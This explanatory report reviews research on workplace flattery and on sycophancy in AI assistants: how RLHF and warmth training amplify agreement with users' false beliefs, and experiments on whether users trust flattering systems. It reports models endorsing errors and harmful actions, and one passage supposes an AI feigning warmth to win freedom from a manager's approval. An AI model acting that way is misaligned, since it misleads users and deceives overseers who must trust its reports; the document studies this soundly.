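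*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) cites Vonk's 2002 paper, *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, for the finding that people judge their flatterers favorably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. If an employee tells his supervisor she is brilliant and she decides he is insincere, she must also discount the compliment, whereas an onlooker can doubt him without giving up any praise.

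Rogers and colleagues list several other reasons why people fail to recognize flattery directed at them. People find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and a compliment can make them feel they owe something in return. Most people also have a fairly good opinion of themselves, so praise seems accurate to them and doesn't seem to need an explanation.

*Negative Effects of Positive Feedback* points out that existing research makes competing predictions about how powerful people respond to a subordinate's praise. Powerful people tend to be optimistic and attentive to social rewards, which might lead them to embrace the praise. But hearing so much praise might make them more careful, and they may discount it. The paper raises the possibility that they then think worse of the subordinate who offered it.

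Onlookers judge everyone involved more harshly, including the target. Rogers and colleagues ran seven main and six supplementary studies, with 4,612 participants in total, on how people see leaders who reward flattery. Observers often concluded that a leader who granted a flatterer a favor had naively believed the flattery. They thought her less competent, and their view of her affected how committed they felt to her and how fair they thought the organization was. Judgments of her warmth were mixed, and an unfamiliar leader could seem warmer for granting the favor, presumably because newcomers saw the generosity and knew less about whom it harmed.

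Rogers and colleagues attribute the charge of naivety to people's tendency to assume that others share their view. Observers see through the flattery and expect any sensible leader to do the same. If she rewards the flatterer anyway, they infer that she didn't recognize the flattery, although she may have understood his motive and had another reason to grant the favor.

The research supports the claim that onlookers are more suspicious than targets, but not that they are more accurate. In studies like these, researchers usually construct the flattery themselves, so there is no sincere employee for an onlooker to misjudge. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that a compliment can be purely prosocial.

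Onlookers also have their own interests. A colleague who watches the boss reward a flatterer has missed out on that reward. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied reactions to compliments that appeared sincere. They argue that observers may think well of the flatterer on reflection, but also spontaneously compare themselves with the person receiving the compliment. An onlooker who compares unfavorably may resent the flatterer for reasons unrelated to his honesty. An outside reviewer is most useful when he has no stake in the outcome, but even then he should be able to explain why he is suspicious.

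### When people mean it and want credit for it

Many people belong in both of the groups that the evaluator has so far been trying to separate, the sincere and the insincere. An employee can want his boss to succeed and also want her to notice how much he has helped.

Adam Grant and David Mayer tested this combination in a 2009 paper, *Good Soldiers and Good Actors*, whose title refers to Bolino's contrast. They studied two field samples of employees and used more than one source of data, so the results did not depend only on self-reports. They measured prosocial motives, meaning a desire to benefit others, and impression-management motives. If impression-management motives displaced prosocial ones, employees who cared about their image should have been poor citizens.

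Grant and Mayer found that prosocial motives had a stronger association with helping, courtesy and initiative among employees who also cared about making a good impression. They suggest that these employees look for ways to help others that also make them look good. Someone who wants to help but doesn't care who notices may put effort into things that colleagues never see, or that nobody would count as good citizenship at work.

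The second study also measured voice, or speaking up with suggestions or concerns that challenge how things are done. Only prosocial motives predicted it. This fits Asadullah and colleagues' distinction between affiliative behavior, which strengthens relationships, and challenging behavior, which can damage them. Helping a colleague pleases and benefits them, so an employee with either motive has reason to do it. Telling the boss that her plan won't work may benefit her without pleasing her, so an employee who mainly wants to look good has less reason to do it.

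The voice result comes from a single study, and some bosses admire people who challenge them, so speaking up can also be a way to impress. It is still the most useful result here for judging benevolence, because the two motives affect speaking up differently.

Other research suggests that ingratiation and real help often occur together. Asadullah and colleagues surveyed hotel employees and found that those who ingratiated more also helped their co-workers and supervisors more, and that this helping partly explained why supervisors were more satisfied with them. They measured everything at one time, so they can't show that ingratiation caused the helping. But if the association is real, an employee whom a supervisor identifies as an ingratiator is also more likely than average to be helpful.

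Kacmar, Carlson and Bratton (2004), in *Situational and Dispositional Factors as Antecedents of Ingratiatory Behaviors in Organizational Settings*, argue that employees who already have a good relationship with their supervisor may keep ingratiating themselves with compliments and favors to preserve it. Between friends, the same behavior would count as looking after the friendship.

People may not know which motive they are acting on. Vonk's entry says that much ingratiation is unconscious, and that an ingratiator may come away feeling that the two of them get along well. Jones called this an "autistic conspiracy". The ingratiator doesn't notice that he wants something, the target doesn't notice that she is enjoying the flattery, and neither has much reason to examine the exchange. If asked whether he was sincere, such an employee would honestly say yes. But his answer would reveal very little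 about what he would do if the target's interests and her approval required different things, a choice he may never have had to make.

Wrongly accusing someone of ingratiation also does harm. Using written scenarios, Mcilveene, Davis and White (2024) found in *How could you think that?* that when a supervisor misreads an employee's reasons for helping, the employee's later citizenship behavior falls. A supervisor who assumes that every favor is self-serving may therefore receive fewer favors and take the decline as confirmation of her suspicion.

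Ingratiation is only weak evidence against goodwill, just as compliments are only weak evidence for it. If a supervisor becomes certain that an employee praised her plan to please her, she has learned that he wants her approval, but most people who wish her well want that too. She would learn much more about his goodwill by finding out that he had known the plan would fail.

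## How does training on human approval produce warmth and deference in AI systems?

Companies that build AI systems collect people's judgments of a language model's answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. The companies want helpful answers, and often get them. But people also tend to like answers that agree with them or treat them kindly, so the training also reinforces agreement and kindness.

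### From ratings to rewards

A language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of human writing. Developers then train it further to behave as an assistant, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

Training on human approval begins with people comparing answers. Suppose a buyer writes that Supplier A is the cheapest over three years, but she is wrong because she left out the delivery charges. The model produces two answers. One agrees with her and compliments her on thinking long-term, and the other points out the delivery charges. A rater picks the one they think is better, and the developers collect many such choices.

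Next, the developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score, called a reward, and the gap between two rewards should reflect how often raters pick one answer over the other. In the widely used Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer over the second. The gap is zero if raters split evenly, and about 0.2 if 55 of 100 choose the agreeing answer, which makes the odds 55 to 45.

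Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They don't need a person to read each new answer, because the reward model, which was trained on human approval, supplies the score.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

Developers usually maximize the average reward minus β times the divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They subtract this penalty because a model trained on the reward alone can learn to give odd answers that score well without being good. With a smaller β, the reward can change the model more.

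The solution has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. For that to be true, reward − β × ln(new probability ÷ old probability) has to be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z

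For each prompt, Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the quantity that divides the reward in this formula, so their version contains exp(β × reward).

Suppose the original model agrees with the buyer half the time and corrects her the other half, and raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45. The table shows how often the adjusted model would agree with her for several illustrative values of β.

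| β | Factor by which the odds of agreeing rise | How often the adjusted model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% |

Of every 100 raters, 55 preferred the response that agreed with the buyer's mistake and 45 chose the correction, a preference most people would call slight. When β is 1, the model agrees at exactly that rate, 55% of the time. When β is 0.1, it endorses the mistake nearly nine times out of ten, though none of the raters asked for this.

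The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the original model had agreed with her only 1 percent of the time, the same reward at a β of 0.1 would raise the figure to just 7 percent. More generally, Shapira and colleagues note that training can do little to shift a model that already gives one answer almost every time. The shift is largest when either answer was reasonably likely.

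The formula applies to any feature of an answer that raters like. If raters slightly prefer answers that thank the user for a correction, praise her question, or leave the decision to her, the adjusted model will do these things more often. Shapira and colleagues prove the result for behavior in general but tested it only on agreement with false beliefs.

### What raters reward

Whether this training makes a model sycophantic therefore depends on what raters prefer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in several leading assistants across different kinds of task, according to *„No přesně!“ Proč AI nadšeně souhlasí i ve chvíli*, a Czech explainer from Centrum.cz. The paper also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Those assistants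 are long out of date, but the second finding is about people, so it is more likely to still hold.

Shapira and colleagues studied how a bias in the ratings gets into the model. They point out that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting answer can create a gap between the two kinds. For each prompt, they convert raters' preferences in these comparisons into log-odds and average them. If the average is positive and the reward model fits the ratings well, the reward favors agreement, and even light training pressure makes the model more sycophantic.

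The average can be negative even if raters favor most of the agreeing answers. Suppose the model can agree with the buyer in ten equally likely ways, and raters compare each with the same correction. They prefer nine of the agreeing answers 55 percent of the time, but the tenth is such blatant flattery that they prefer it only 5 percent of the time. The first nine contribute about 0.2 each and the tenth contributes about −2.9, so the average is negative. Light pressure would make the model agree slightly less often.

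Strong pressure would do the opposite. At a β of 0.1, the blatant answer almost disappears, but each of the other nine becomes about seven times as likely relative to the correction. A model that originally agreed half the time would now agree 87 percent of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that strong pressure can reverse the direction of the shift because its effect depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers. In the example, raters who punish only crude flattery train the model to flatter more skillfully, much as supervisors who catch only clumsy ingratiators keep rewarding the skilled ones.

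Raters might favor agreement because it seems kinder to the user, even when they know she is wrong. They might also share her mistake and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this second bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The conjecture applies directly to the purchasing record, where the staff who asked the questions gave the ratings. It may also apply to products that learn from their users' ratings, as OpenAI's GPT-4o did in an update that the company withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

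Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

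On most prompts, then, the reward favored the correction. Training on approval can make a model more or less honest, depending on what the user asks and how. In another test, the researchers had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. The more answers the model wrote, the more sycophantic the selected answers became on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and the less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

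These results support the proposed mechanism. The figure of 30 to 40 percent is less certain because the researchers instructed a model to agree or correct, and answers written without those instructions might score differently. The theory also assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization, which no developer has.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false belief. In the original example with two answers, the right penalty is 0.2, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the model agreeing with the buyer half the time. That is still often, because the penalty stops training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't remove the sycophancy it already had.

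It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

Penalizing a model for false agreement does not change its friendly tone. That would be harmless if the model's tone were unrelated to its accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether the two are related.

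Their study, published in *Nature* in April 2026, defines a model's warmth as "the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent", which is very close to the definition of a benevolence cue. Warmth in this sense depends on how the text affects its readers, so a model can be extremely warm without intending anything.

The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 ChatGPT responses. They had GPT-4o rewrite each response more warmly, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts the same. The rewrites used more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. The researchers then trained five models to imitate the rewrites: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o.

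To check that the training had worked, the researchers measured how much better a text fits after a phrase such as "My friend said" than after one such as "The stranger said". Warmth by this measure rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warmth-trained versions of each model on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 percent, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, or about 60 percent relative to each task's original error rate. The paper's abstract gives a higher range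 of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions.

The researchers then added personal remarks, wrong beliefs or both to the same questions. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of emotion | 8.9 |
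| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, the warm models were about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief. The comparison used the same questions with and without the belief, so errors the models would have made anyway don't inflate the measure of sycophancy.

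Expressions of sadness affected the gap more than any other personal remark, while expressions of anger and happiness made no significant difference. If the finding carries over to purchasing, a buyer who mentions a miserable week would be at greater risk of getting a wrong answer from a warm model. People also soften the truth for a struggling friend, which is sometimes kind, but it is harder to see the kindness in giving someone a wrong medical answer because she is sad.

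The researchers checked whether warmth training had damaged the models in some general way. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their answers were shorter. Adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors, but only to 7.0 points.

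In the most informative check, three of the models were trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so training on rewritten conversations was not enough to cause the damage. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, caused similar but smaller and less consistent damage.

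Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the warm and cold texts may have differed in more than warmth. They also compared only 50 of the rewritten responses with the originals, so a few changes of substance could have entered the training data. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, and commercial developers may use more elaborate methods that make models warmer without making them less accurate. Still, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one design, because it was consistent across five models.

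Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to imitate warm text rather than training them on human approval, and false agreement increased as a side effect. They suggest that warmth and evasion often occur together in human conversations, so a model that learns one may pick up the other. They also suggest that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when developers first trained the models, and that warmth training then amplified the effect. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because all five models had already been trained as assistants.

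The study makes an assistant's warm manner harder for the purchasing manager to interpret. A warmer assistant may be more likely to let mistakes pass, and general tests of its ability might not reveal this.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Newer systems appear to be less sycophantic than those of 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 gave over two-thirds fewer sycophantic responses than earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT*. The article also cites researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, who reported safety improvements in GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence.

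OpenAI's figure measures a reduction in sycophancy, so we can infer little from it about how much remains. If a model had been sycophantic in 15 percent of its answers, a two-thirds reduction would leave 5 percent, or 30 answers in a record of 600. The outside studies mostly concern vulnerable users, and a model can become safer for them while still being too agreeable about a choice of supplier.

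WTOP's *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) describes research published in *Science* in March 2026, in which 11 leading AI systems affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often, on average, than other people did. When a user asked about leaving trash hanging from a branch in a park that had no trash cans, ChatGPT blamed the park and called the user "commendable" for looking for one. This is social sycophancy, which a test that measures only agreement with factual errors would miss.

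Users disagree about whether ChatGPT has improved, and some suspect its flattery has only become harder to spot. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and in a new conversation that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with "part of" the first claim and replied "Broadly, yes" to the second, qualifying both answers. The journalist saw a slight shift toward the user's position. But the evidence may support one claim better than the other, in which case an impartial assistant would also answer them differently.

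AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the amount of sycophancy also varies with how users phrase their input and how certain they claim to be. Two departments could therefore use the same model and see quite different amounts of sycophancy.

Researchers are still working on remedies. Lorenzo de la Loza and Vijay Madisetti of the Georgia Institute of Technology curbed the behavior in a study published on September 30, 2026, according to Clubic's *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort*.

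A study presented at the EMNLP conference in October 2026 suggests that a remedy for one kind of sycophancy may not affect another. According to Clubic's *« Tu as raison »*, the researchers found separate internal representations of flattery, sycophantic agreement and well-founded agreement in the models they studied, and could strengthen or weaken each one without much effect on the other two.

Features that researchers can adjust separately may still change together when a model learns from text in which they usually occur together. This could explain why warmth training increases false agreement. A developer could still reduce false agreement without changing the compliments. The purchasing assistant would then give more accurate answers, but its manner would still be no evidence of goodwill.

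### What an AI system could have to gain

Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as wanting the truster's good without a selfish motive. An AI system has no career to advance, but if it has no motives at all, it doesn't want the truster's good either, so it meets only half of the definition.

The company that sells the system does have a profit motive. The *Science* study warns of "perverse incentives", because people trust and prefer systems that affirm them, which drives engagement. Similarly, when a shop orders its staff to smile, the smiles may increase sales, but they are better evidence of the shop's policy than of how any employee feels toward a customer.

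An AI system's warmth may be a trained habit with no aim behind it. RLHF makes some answers more likely, and nothing in its mathematics requires the model to want anything. A compliment can become a likely way to open an answer, just as "Yours sincerely" is a likely way to end a letter. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of sycophancy fits this reading because it covers any output that affirms a user's stated belief, whether or not the belief is correct. Clubic also attributes chatbots' flattery to their training rather than to kindness or a desire to please.

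If the assistant is warm out of habit, it has no selfish motive for the purchasing manager to uncover. Its warmth misleads her because people expect warmth to reflect how the other party regards them, but the assistant learned its warmth from what raters liked in other conversations and would be just as pleasant about a terrible plan. Its habits may still help her, since raters often reward corrections too, but only as far as the raters' preferences match her department's needs.

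Alternatively, training may have given the system the aim of winning approval, so that it works out what will please each person and does that. This aim would be close to what Mayer and colleagues call an "egocentric profit motive", with approval as the profit. Such a system would be helpful whenever the user could tell help from flattery. It might correct an expert who would notice the error, but agree with a novice who wouldn't. Its warmth would mislead the novice more, because she would get worse advice delivered with the same friendliness.

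A system could treat users differently out of habit, without having this aim, if raters reacted differently to confident and hesitant users during training. AISI's finding about stated certainty is compatible with both explanations.

Warmth could also be a deliberate strategy. A system that aimed to act without supervision might please people because they give more authority to assistants they like. This case is the most like an employee who flatters his boss to get a promotion. The warmth would be most misleading while a manager was deciding whether to stop requiring her approval for the system's actions, since the system would have the most to gain from pleasing her then. Once she stopped requiring it, the system might have no further reason to be agreeable.

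A trained habit can explain the results reported by Shapira and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, and it is a simpler explanation than a strategy. But six months of polite exchanges can't rule out a strategy, because a strategic system would have been polite too.

Some people would reject all three possibilities as irrelevant because they think an AI system can't be benevolent at all. On this view, a language model has no wants and cares about nobody. Centrum.cz similarly argues that a model has no subjective convictions and only generates the continuation that best suits the conversation. If this is right, an assistant's warmth is no more a sign of goodwill than a recorded message thanking callers for their patience. Any goodwill would have to be the developer's, and a friendly manner is weak evidence of that too, since friendliness keeps customers.

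This objection is strong against treating warmth as a sign of feeling, but weaker against judging how a system treats people. Of two systems that feel nothing, one may tell the buyer about delivery charges she would rather not hear about, while the other lets her sign the contract without mentioning them. The difference matters to the department as much as it would between two employees. The first system could count as benevolent in a functional sense, because it serves the user's interests even when she approves of it less as a result. A manager who thinks "benevolent" is the wrong word for a machine can avoid it, but she still needs to know which of the two systems she has.

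## Do people credit sycophantic AI systems with goodwill?

Users can't see how training shaped an assistant, so they judge its goodwill mostly from how it treats them. In the largest experiments, people rated a system that took their side slightly higher for goodwill and honesty than one that told them they were wrong. Smaller experiments found no such advantage, or found that flattery made a system seem fake. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers compared flattery with and how easily participants could spot it.

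### How often AI systems take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the *Science* study behind the example of the trash left in the park. Before testing people, they measured how often 11 AI systems endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They calculated the share of approvals among replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's action.

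The study used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions. In one of these statements, the writer considered pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

| Messages from users | Endorsed by people | Endorsed by AI systems, on average |
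|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 39% | 48% more |
| Forum posts about a quarrel | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful actions | No comparison | 47% |

The human figure for the forum posts is zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote. The study reports that AI systems affirm users 49 percent more often than people do. This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined and the chart for the advice requests shows each system's difference from the human rate of 39 percent. If so, AI systems favored the user in about 87 of every 100 clear verdicts on the advice requests, compared with 39 of every 100 for people.

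The median system gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the advice requests (about 29 percent) and 1,432 of the harmful statements (about 22 percent). Other replies endorsed the action only implicitly or took no position. The 47 percent approval rate for harmful plans therefore applies only to replies with a clear verdict, although Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that AI systems also endorsed users more than people did when replies were counted in other ways.

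The researchers tested these systems between March and August 2025, and developers have since released many newer ones.

### What taking someone's side does to trust

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four forum posts that readers had voted against. Each then read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong.

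One of these experiments, with 804 participants, also varied whether the reply's tone was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the other, the researchers told some of the 801 participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although an AI system had written all of the replies.

In the remaining experiment, 800 participants described a quarrel from their own lives to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model either to justify the participant's actions or to condemn them.

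Participants the system sided with felt more in the right than the others, by 62 percent in the tone experiment, 43 percent in the source experiment and 25 percent in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologize or try to repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

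The participants then rated the system on a questionnaire, listed in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, that produces two scores from 0 to 7. For moral trust, they rated how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine the system was, and how much integrity and goodwill it had. For performance trust, they rated how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous it was.

The next table shows how many points taking the participant's side added to each score, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

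| Experiment | Moral trust | Performance trust |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) |
| Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed source | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) |
| Live conversation about a real quarrel | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |

Moral trust was 6 percent higher in the tone experiment and 9 percent higher in the live conversations. Performance trust was 6 and 8 percent higher, respectively.

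These effects are real but modest. The sycophantic system scored 0.45 points, or 9 percent, higher for moral trust, which implies that the condemning system scored about 5 out of 7. People therefore thought fairly well of the condemning system even though it had told them throughout the conversation that their behavior was unacceptable. Judging from the confidence interval, the difference was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. At that size, a randomly chosen participant who had talked to the sycophantic system would give a higher score than one who had talked to the condemning system about 58 times out of 100.

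The moral trust score includes benevolence but doesn't measure it separately. "Has goodwill" and "considerate" come close to what Mayer and colleagues mean by benevolence, but "truthful" and "has integrity" belong under integrity. Because the score combines all six items, perceived goodwill could account for most of the increase or almost none of it.

Performance trust rose by almost the same amount as moral trust. Since agreeing with someone about a quarrel doesn't show that a system is meticulous, this suggests that participants formed a good general impression of the system that influenced every rating. That impression probably led them to credit the system with more goodwill too, but the experiments give no sign that they singled out goodwill.

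Moral trust depended more on who participants thought had written the reply than on whether it was sycophantic. Participants who thought a person had written it rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on performance trust. People seem more reluctant to credit a machine with good character than with competence. Even so, sycophantic replies affected how right participants felt, and how willing they were to make amends, about as much when they knew the author was an AI system as when they thought it was a person.

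### A reward for flattery or a penalty for criticism?

These experiments compared support with condemnation, so the gap in moral trust could mean that support raised trust, condemnation lowered it, or both. In the live conversations, the critical model had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the participant had done. Someone who had behaved decently would have good reason to doubt the goodwill of a system that kept condemning them.

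Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments lacked a neutral condition. They explain that one is hard to design because participants often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. Other researchers have tried to study replies that fall between the extremes.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one was mildly sycophantic, and one was strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions. In the other, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones.

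Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They also trusted it less than the version without instructions. Neither sycophantic version did reliably better than the version without instructions on any of these measures. Participants seem to have rated the system lower for disagreeing, but no higher for added flattery.

The version without instructions was already moderately agreeable, though. On a standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, versus 54.8 percent for the accurate version and 89.5 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, its accuracy was 59.6 percent, versus 81.9 percent for the accurate version and 8.7 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. Its results may therefore already include any benefit that moderate agreeableness brings.

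The study also had only about 50 people per version in each task, so a comparison between two versions could easily miss an advantage as small as the one in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations.

The email study is the closest of these experiments to office work. The final emails were about equally good whichever version of the assistant people had used, so those who preferred an agreeable assistant did not end up with worse writing. However, an automated grader judged the emails, and both tasks were short and simple. An agreeable assistant could do more harm when reviewing a buyer's contract than when helping her write a complaint about headphones.

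Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, tested a wider range of replies. They wrote critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic replies to people in work and personal conflicts. An affirmative reply supports the user politely and within limits, while a hyper-sycophantic one glorifies the user's point of view. About 1,000 participants read the conflicts and rated the replies.

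Trust and perceived competence followed an inverted U, rising as the AI became less critical and falling as it approached the most flattering end of the range. This pattern is consistent with the other results, because a study comparing condemnation with ordinary agreement will find that agreement raises trust, while one comparing ordinary agreement with gushing praise may find that praise lowers it.

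The participants in this study read a series of replies, and an exaggerated answer is easier to recognize after a measured one. They also judged replies to someone else's conflict. A user who gets one flattering answer about her own problem has no measured answer to compare it with, and may accept more flattery before she becomes suspicious.

### When flattery makes a system seem fake

Praise and agreement can affect perceived sincerity differently, so it helps to vary them separately. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, did this with 224 participants, who each discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. Every version first presented the technology's benefits and risks and asked for the participant's opinion. Two versions then continued to present both sides, while the other two gave only arguments that supported the participant's opinion. In each pair,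 one version praised the participant and the other kept a neutral, professional tone.

Sun and Wang then measured how authentic the system seemed by asking participants whether its responses felt artificial or insincere, and whether it was "pretending something just to please its users." They reversed the scores, so a higher number on the seven-point scale means the system seemed more authentic.

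| Tone | Kept giving both sides | Adopted the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

The complimentary system seemed less authentic when it adopted the participant's view, while the neutral system seemed more authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought but suspect a strategy when they see several at once. A system that comes around to someone's opinion without praising them may also look as if their argument convinced it.

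The standard errors suggest that neither the 0.48-point drop nor the 0.38-point rise is clearly distinguishable from chance on its own. The evidence is stronger that adopting the participant's view had a different effect in each tone. Participants also noticed little difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81.

Agreement kept some of its advantages even when it seemed fake. Participants felt less irritated and looked for fewer flaws when the system adopted their view, and those who reacted this way also trusted its competence more. Compliments made the system feel more like a social presence, which was also associated with higher trust.

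The tone experiment by Cheng and colleagues contains a similar hint. Taking the participant's side raised moral trust by an estimated 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was machine-like. If the effect of 0.61 in the earlier table applies to machine-like replies, as the pattern of results suggests, the effect for warm replies is only about 0.04 points. The average of the two would be about 0.33 points, consistent with the reported 6 percent increase. The source experiment used only machine-like replies and found an effect of 0.68.

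The evidence for this difference is weak, since its confidence interval runs from −1.14 to almost zero. But two separate experiments suggest that agreement is more convincing without a display of affection. If that is right, the purchasing assistant's constant compliments may make its agreement look less sincere, and an assistant that endorsed just as many bad plans with fewer compliments would be harder to catch.

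*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) found a much clearer loss of trust. Carro asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave a first answer, consulted an AI system and then gave a final answer. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half a version that agreed with whatever they had said. Everyone had to use the system for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

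Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version. The second figure may overstate their trust, because following a system that always agrees means sticking to one's own guess.

Carro showed half of each group the correct answer after each question, to find out whether people objected to the agreement itself or to the errors it caused. In the sycophantic group, reported trust fell significantly among those who saw the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Visible errors seem to matter, but each subgroup had only about 25 people. A significant result in one subgroup and not the other also doesn't show that the two differ.

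Some people became suspicious without seeing an error. Sixteen of those who never saw the correct answers kept using the sycophantic system and following it, but fifteen of them said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate, and twelve said this was because it tended to agree with them. They may have kept using it because it was quick or because they had nothing better to consult, though a log of their choices would have made them look like satisfied users.

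Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated. She also excluded participants whose system gave accurate answers when it was supposed to agree, so the experiment tested only extreme sycophancy. Her trust questions concern the system in general and don't separate goodwill from competence, so participants may simply have decided it was useless.

### What separates the results

The experiments differ in several ways at once. The table compares them by how easily participants could check the system and how easily they could notice that it was trying to please them.

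| Study | Could participants check the answers? | How easy was the sycophancy to notice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | No, the question was who had behaved badly | Hard, with one reply or conversation and no alternative to compare | More trust than in a critical system |
| Naveed and Fain | Mostly not | Fairly hard, with the same version throughout | No clear difference from a system without instructions |
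| Yu and Rau | No | Easier, with a series of replies that included extreme praise | Most trust between the extremes |
| Sun and Wang | Only in part | Easier when the system combined praise with agreement | Less authentic if complimentary, more authentic if neutral |
| Carro | Yes, for half of them | Easy, since it agreed with every guess | Less trust than in ordinary ChatGPT |

Differences in how noticeable the sycophancy was explain more of the results than visible errors do. This explanation also fits the research on human flattery, in which people think less of someone once they recognize an attempt to please them. Visible errors can't explain why trust fell in Yu and Rau's study when the replies became extravagant, because the participants had no answer key.

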